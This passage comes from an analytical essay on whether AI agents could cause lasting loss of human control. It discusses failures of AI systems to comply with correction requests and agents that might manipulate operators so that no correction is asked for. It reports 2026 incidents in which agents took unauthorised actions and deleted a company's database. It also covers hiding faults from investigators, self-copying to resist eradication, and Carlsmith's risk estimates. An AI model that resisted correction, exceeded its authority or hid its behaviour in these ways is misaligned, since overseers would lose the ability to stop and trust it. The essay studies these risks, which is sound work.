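The reply is that the norm must also hold in situations unlike training, where one part of Thorstad's argument would hold up better than the other. A request is useful evidence only if the person might know better. In the off-switch game with symmetrical stakes, an agent that is 99 per cent sure it is right should defer only to someone who is right more than 99 per cent of the time. As agents become better judges than their owners in some field, they will have less reason of this kind to defer. Respect for people's wishes has no such threshold, because it applies even when the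 owner is wrong. So the more capable the agent, the more its deference depends on whether training has really taught it that respect.

The evidence on how far such respect generalises is mixed. Qwen failed to comply in 0.9 per cent of cases on SWE-bench and 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench, although both consist of software tasks and the requests were the same. Thorstad could fairly answer that nothing terrible depended on these requests, and that agents would take an urgent warning of catastrophe more seriously. He may be right, but developers can't easily check. Nobody can safely run a real test of the most important case, in which a highly capable agent could prevent its own correction and has a great deal to gain by doing so.

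The norm also has to apply before anyone makes a request, because an agent that always complies when asked may still learn to hide what it does so that nobody asks. Biyani and colleagues tested only how agents responded to requests that had already arrived, and they acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would have scored as fully compliant.

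## When failed correction becomes lasting loss of control

If the shop agent ignores its owner's request to stop, she can still ask the bank to freeze its account. If that doesn't work, she can ask the hosting company to cut off its server. One failed correction is therefore weak evidence for SCALE, the premise that failures could be large and permanent. For a loss of control to last, the agent would also have to get around later attempts, including ones people think of only after earlier ones fail.

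### Four degrees of failure

The mildest failure is an unwanted action that people notice and reverse, such as when the shop agent orders 5,000 mugs and the owner sends most of them back. Nobody was trying to stop the agent, so it had to adapt only to obstacles to its task. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith imagines a lab that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down.

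An AI system can do damage that people can't undo, even if the system is easy to stop. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. Even if the data was lost permanently, that doesn't mean the company permanently lost control of the agent.

A more serious failure occurs when people can't stop a system for a time. If it acts before anyone notices, as it may, it doesn't have to adapt to people at all. Once people notice, it has to adapt to new passwords, frozen accounts and disconnected machines, while they learn from each attempt to stop it.

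Worse still, a system might gain lasting control over one domain, such as a region's electricity supply, while people stay in charge of everything else. To keep that control, it would have to deal for years with worn-out equipment, new laws, engineers who refuse to work for it and rivals built to replace it.

People's dependence on the system could spare it much of this effort. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how AI-managed operations could become so fast that only more AI can keep up, while people lose the skills needed to take charge again. The system would then be too disruptive to shut off, like a power grid, so even a mediocre planner could keep control of a domain.

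Carlsmith briefly considers arrangements in which people share power with AI systems that they can't correct, or could correct only with unacceptable consequences. He doubts that these arrangements would be stable. A system with long-term goals would still have a reason to gain more power, and it would have more opportunities to do so while it remained in place.

The most severe loss of control is the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Many competing AI systems could leave people powerless even if no single AI ruled the world. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans, even though no one person or institution rules the world.

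Permanence is a very demanding condition. Suppose that people have a 5 per cent chance each year of regaining control. The chance that they fail for 50 years in a row is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. For the loss to be permanent, their yearly chance of success would have to shrink. If it halved every year, the chance that they never succeeded would be

(1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × (1 − 0.0125) × … ≈ 0.90.

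The system could cause this decline by steadily strengthening its position, but people could also cause it by forgetting how to manage without the system.

### The dispute over the 2026 incidents

The dispute is mainly about the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents stuck on their assigned tasks took unauthorised actions against Hugging Face. Stuart Russell calls it a loss of control and warns that similar events could easily happen in financial markets, the Hindustan Times reported. On the scale above, these were agents that people couldn't stop for a time.

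Other incidents followed or came to light. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks such incidents, counted 11.3 reports a day in the 30 days to August 7, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. But the increase doesn't show that individual agents have become harder to control, because reports could also rise if more people use agents or look for incidents.

Critics object to how people describe these events. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines but obscures important issues. Eryk Salvaggio, a Cambridge researcher cited by the Indian Express, argues that words such as "scheming" can imply intentions that the behaviour doesn't establish. Raghavan and Schneier compare AI systems to genies. In the cases they describe, including the July incident, the system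 did what people asked, but in a way those people didn't want.

Another objection is that people made avoidable mistakes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that known methods would have prevented the July incident, but OpenAI didn't use them. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in evaluations that were mistakenly connected to the internet. The lawyer Petra Molnar told The Indian Express that companies shift responsibility away from themselves by calling their systems autonomous when the harm is spectacular and mere tools when it is mundane.

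These objections are compatible with Russell's claim, because whether people could reliably stop the agents doesn't depend on the agents' goals or on who should have secured the computers. An agent can be out of control for days while trying to do well on an exam. The critics are right, though, that the word "rogue" suggests an agent with a cause of its own, and nobody has shown that these agents had one.

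The incident is therefore strong evidence for ADAPTATION within a task, but provides little evidence about GOAL or CORRECTION. According to The Indian Express, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that people could intervene and that there is little evidence so far of persistent goals. The agents got around existing restrictions, which doesn't show that they would have kept resisting once people tried to stop them.

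Human error matters most for SCALE. If basic precautions would have prevented the incident, it doesn't show that agents can defeat a determined defence. But Narayanan and Kapoor write that people will be able to control more capable agents only with enough investment, and admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

### Why a failure might spread or last

A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Carlsmith notes that if a system copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, it would be very hard to eradicate, and that people might have to shut down the internet to do it. Copies might also coordinate better than groups of people. According to Techdirt, about 700 agents took part in the July incident, while Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR investigate it, had expected to find a few.

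Copies can also fail together. Suppose that 1,000 shops use AI agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous fault. If the faults are independent, about ten shops will have a faulty agent, and the other agents can take over their work. If every shop uses the same model, the average is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance that no agent has the fault and a 1 per cent chance that they all do, which could leave no working agent to take over.

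Different systems might also fail together. Carlsmith suggests that a misaligned agent could behave well for a long time because trying to gain power would be too risky. If other systems caused enough disruption, the risk might fall and the agent might change its behaviour. One failure could therefore trigger others, even if the systems had never communicated.

If AI capabilities improved very rapidly, these problems would be harder to correct because people would have less time to learn from one generation of systems before the next arrived. Carlsmith adds that a lead of a few months over everyone else would give a developer, or an AI system, a much larger advantage than when progress is slow.

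The number of visible failures may also be a poor measure of the danger, because training may only teach a system to hide its faults. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would notice and correct. Visible failures could then become rarer even if the underlying problem remained, and developers might conclude they had solved it.

### Why people might recover control

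AI systems depend heavily on things that people build and maintain. Carlsmith points out that chip factories cost billions of dollars, and that new technology often requires laboratories, workers and slow physical experiments. Such projects would be hard for a system to hide. He considers the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", especially on a large scale. The protection that people get from this dependence will weaken if they automate more of their factories, laboratories and weapons.

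People also change their plans after a failure. Carlsmith gives the example of nuclear accidents, which led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, perhaps to their detriment. The Hindustan Times reports that several American banks are now restricting what their AI agents can access and reviewing how to stop those agents. The leaders of Finland and Norway have called for mandatory tests before release and laws to keep failing systems off the market. People can also use other AI systems to help with defence.

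Small failures can provide a warning before large ones happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think the recent incidents support this, because the agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The public reaction was fierce even though the harm was relatively small. They consider it an open question whether companies will change their behaviour in response.

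Carlsmith is less optimistic about warnings. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began discussing it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but people still haven't solved climate change. He concedes that AI failures could be more immediate and easier to trace to their cause, but competition could still lead companies to use systems they know to be dangerous.

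The warnings have led to some correction so far, but incidents have continued. In November, OpenAI disclosed another from a few weeks earlier, in which an agent prepared an unauthorised action but never carried it out. The evidence from 2026 is encouraging about how visible failures are now, but it can't show how visible they would be if an agent were much better at anticipating its investigators.

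### What people would lose

Bales distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment". Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that they undermine people's ability to build good lives, for instance by making it hard to get food and shelter or form friendships. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

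Power over other people isn't always domination. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and which positions they play. The players consent to this, and the coach uses the power for their benefit, so it would be odd to say the coach disempowers them.

AI systems can gain power without people losing any, just as the traveller's taxi money took nothing from anyone else. To show that AI systems would disempower people, one also has to show that they would take resources people need or use their power in ways that harm people.

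Bales considers whether AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Both reasons apply only within a certain range of ability. A system that is too weak couldn't gain this power, and one that is strong enough might not need human labour or fear human resistance. Bales isn't sure that any system would fall in between. But a system that had no use for people would have less reason to avoid harming them as it changed the world around them.

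Even a system that needed human labour might prefer paying for it to taking it by force, because force would invite retaliation and people might find allies among other AI systems. Trade could still give an AI a great deal of influence, but Bales thinks the argument for disempowerment is most straightforward if force would work better than trade.

The scope of a system's goal also matters. An AI that advises on a single share purchase within the next minute has little reason to control civilisation. One whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, might have reason to direct civilisation's resources towards that goal and prevent even minor human interference. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop such broad goals.

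Narrow goals don't guarantee that people stay in control, however, because many AI systems could together displace people even if none of them aimed to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an extreme case in which AI systems produce culture mainly for each other, and that culture changes too fast for people to understand or meaningfully take part in. In Bales's terms, people in such a world could be disenfranchised even if they were well fed. But this loss of control would be passive and wouldn't require the kind of planning around people that the five premises describe.

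Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. That seems fair, but a lasting loss of influence would be serious even if daily life stayed pleasant.

### Carlsmith's estimate

In 2021, Carlsmith estimated the probability that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

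| Step | Probability | Probability of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power, at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems without unintended power-seeking than to build ones that have this fault but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
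| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

For SCALE, the relevant figure is the 5.4 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment. The last step adds a judgement about how bad disempowerment would be.

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. The original result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent when he used low and high values for every step, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. He also worried that people who multiply many probabilities may not fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true when they judge the later ones. As a partial check, he condensed the argument into three steps with probabilities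 of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gave about 5 per cent. But he was already used to the longer version, so this was hardly an independent test.

Adaptive competence matters most for the first and fifth steps. It helps determine whether anyone can build a system that plans well enough, and whether such a system could keep getting around the people trying to correct it. The next table varies the probabilities of these two steps and leaves the other four unchanged.

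| Chance that people can build such systems | Overall risk if the chance of permanent disempowerment is 10% | If it is 40% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 65% | 1.3% | 5.1% | 10.3% |
| 95% | 1.9% | 7.5% | 15.0% |

Recent progress in games and software is a good reason to raise the first probability. Raising it from 65 to 95 per cent increases the total only from 5.1 to 7.5 per cent. Doubling the fifth probability would double the total, but the evidence for doing so is much weaker, because no AI system has had to hold out for long against people determined to regain control.

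Even if both steps were certain, the total would be only about 20 per cent, because the other four probabilities multiply to 0.198. Much of the remaining doubt is about the third step, which concerns how hard it is to get AI systems' goals right. Raising that step's probability to 80 per cent would double the total without assuming any additional competence.

The table probably understates the effect of competence because it holds the other steps fixed. A more competent planner would be more useful to its owner, which would strengthen the incentive to build it, and it might also hide its faults better. But people might take the danger more seriously if they saw how capable the systems had become.

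### More recent estimates

Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, gave a more pessimistic estimate in 2026. Replying online to a colleague's resignation, he wrote that he personally put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Hindustan Times. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

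This sounds like Carlsmith's revised figure, but the two estimates are of different things. Carlsmith estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and such a catastrophe could leave everyone alive. Hubinger was talking about extinction within ten years, and his short reply didn't specify a cause. Hubinger's estimate implies considerably more danger, because extinction is only one of the outcomes Carlsmith had in mind and Hubinger's period is much shorter.

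Neither figure comes from a representative survey. Carlsmith admits that he and the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it. The same may well be true of safety researchers at AI companies, although they also know more about the systems than most people.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to give probabilities in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They described what they considered the median outcome, in which people and organisations mostly keep control and more and more jobs consist of controlling AI. Somebody could accept that forecast and still put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, because a median forecast gives little information about the worst tenth of outcomes.
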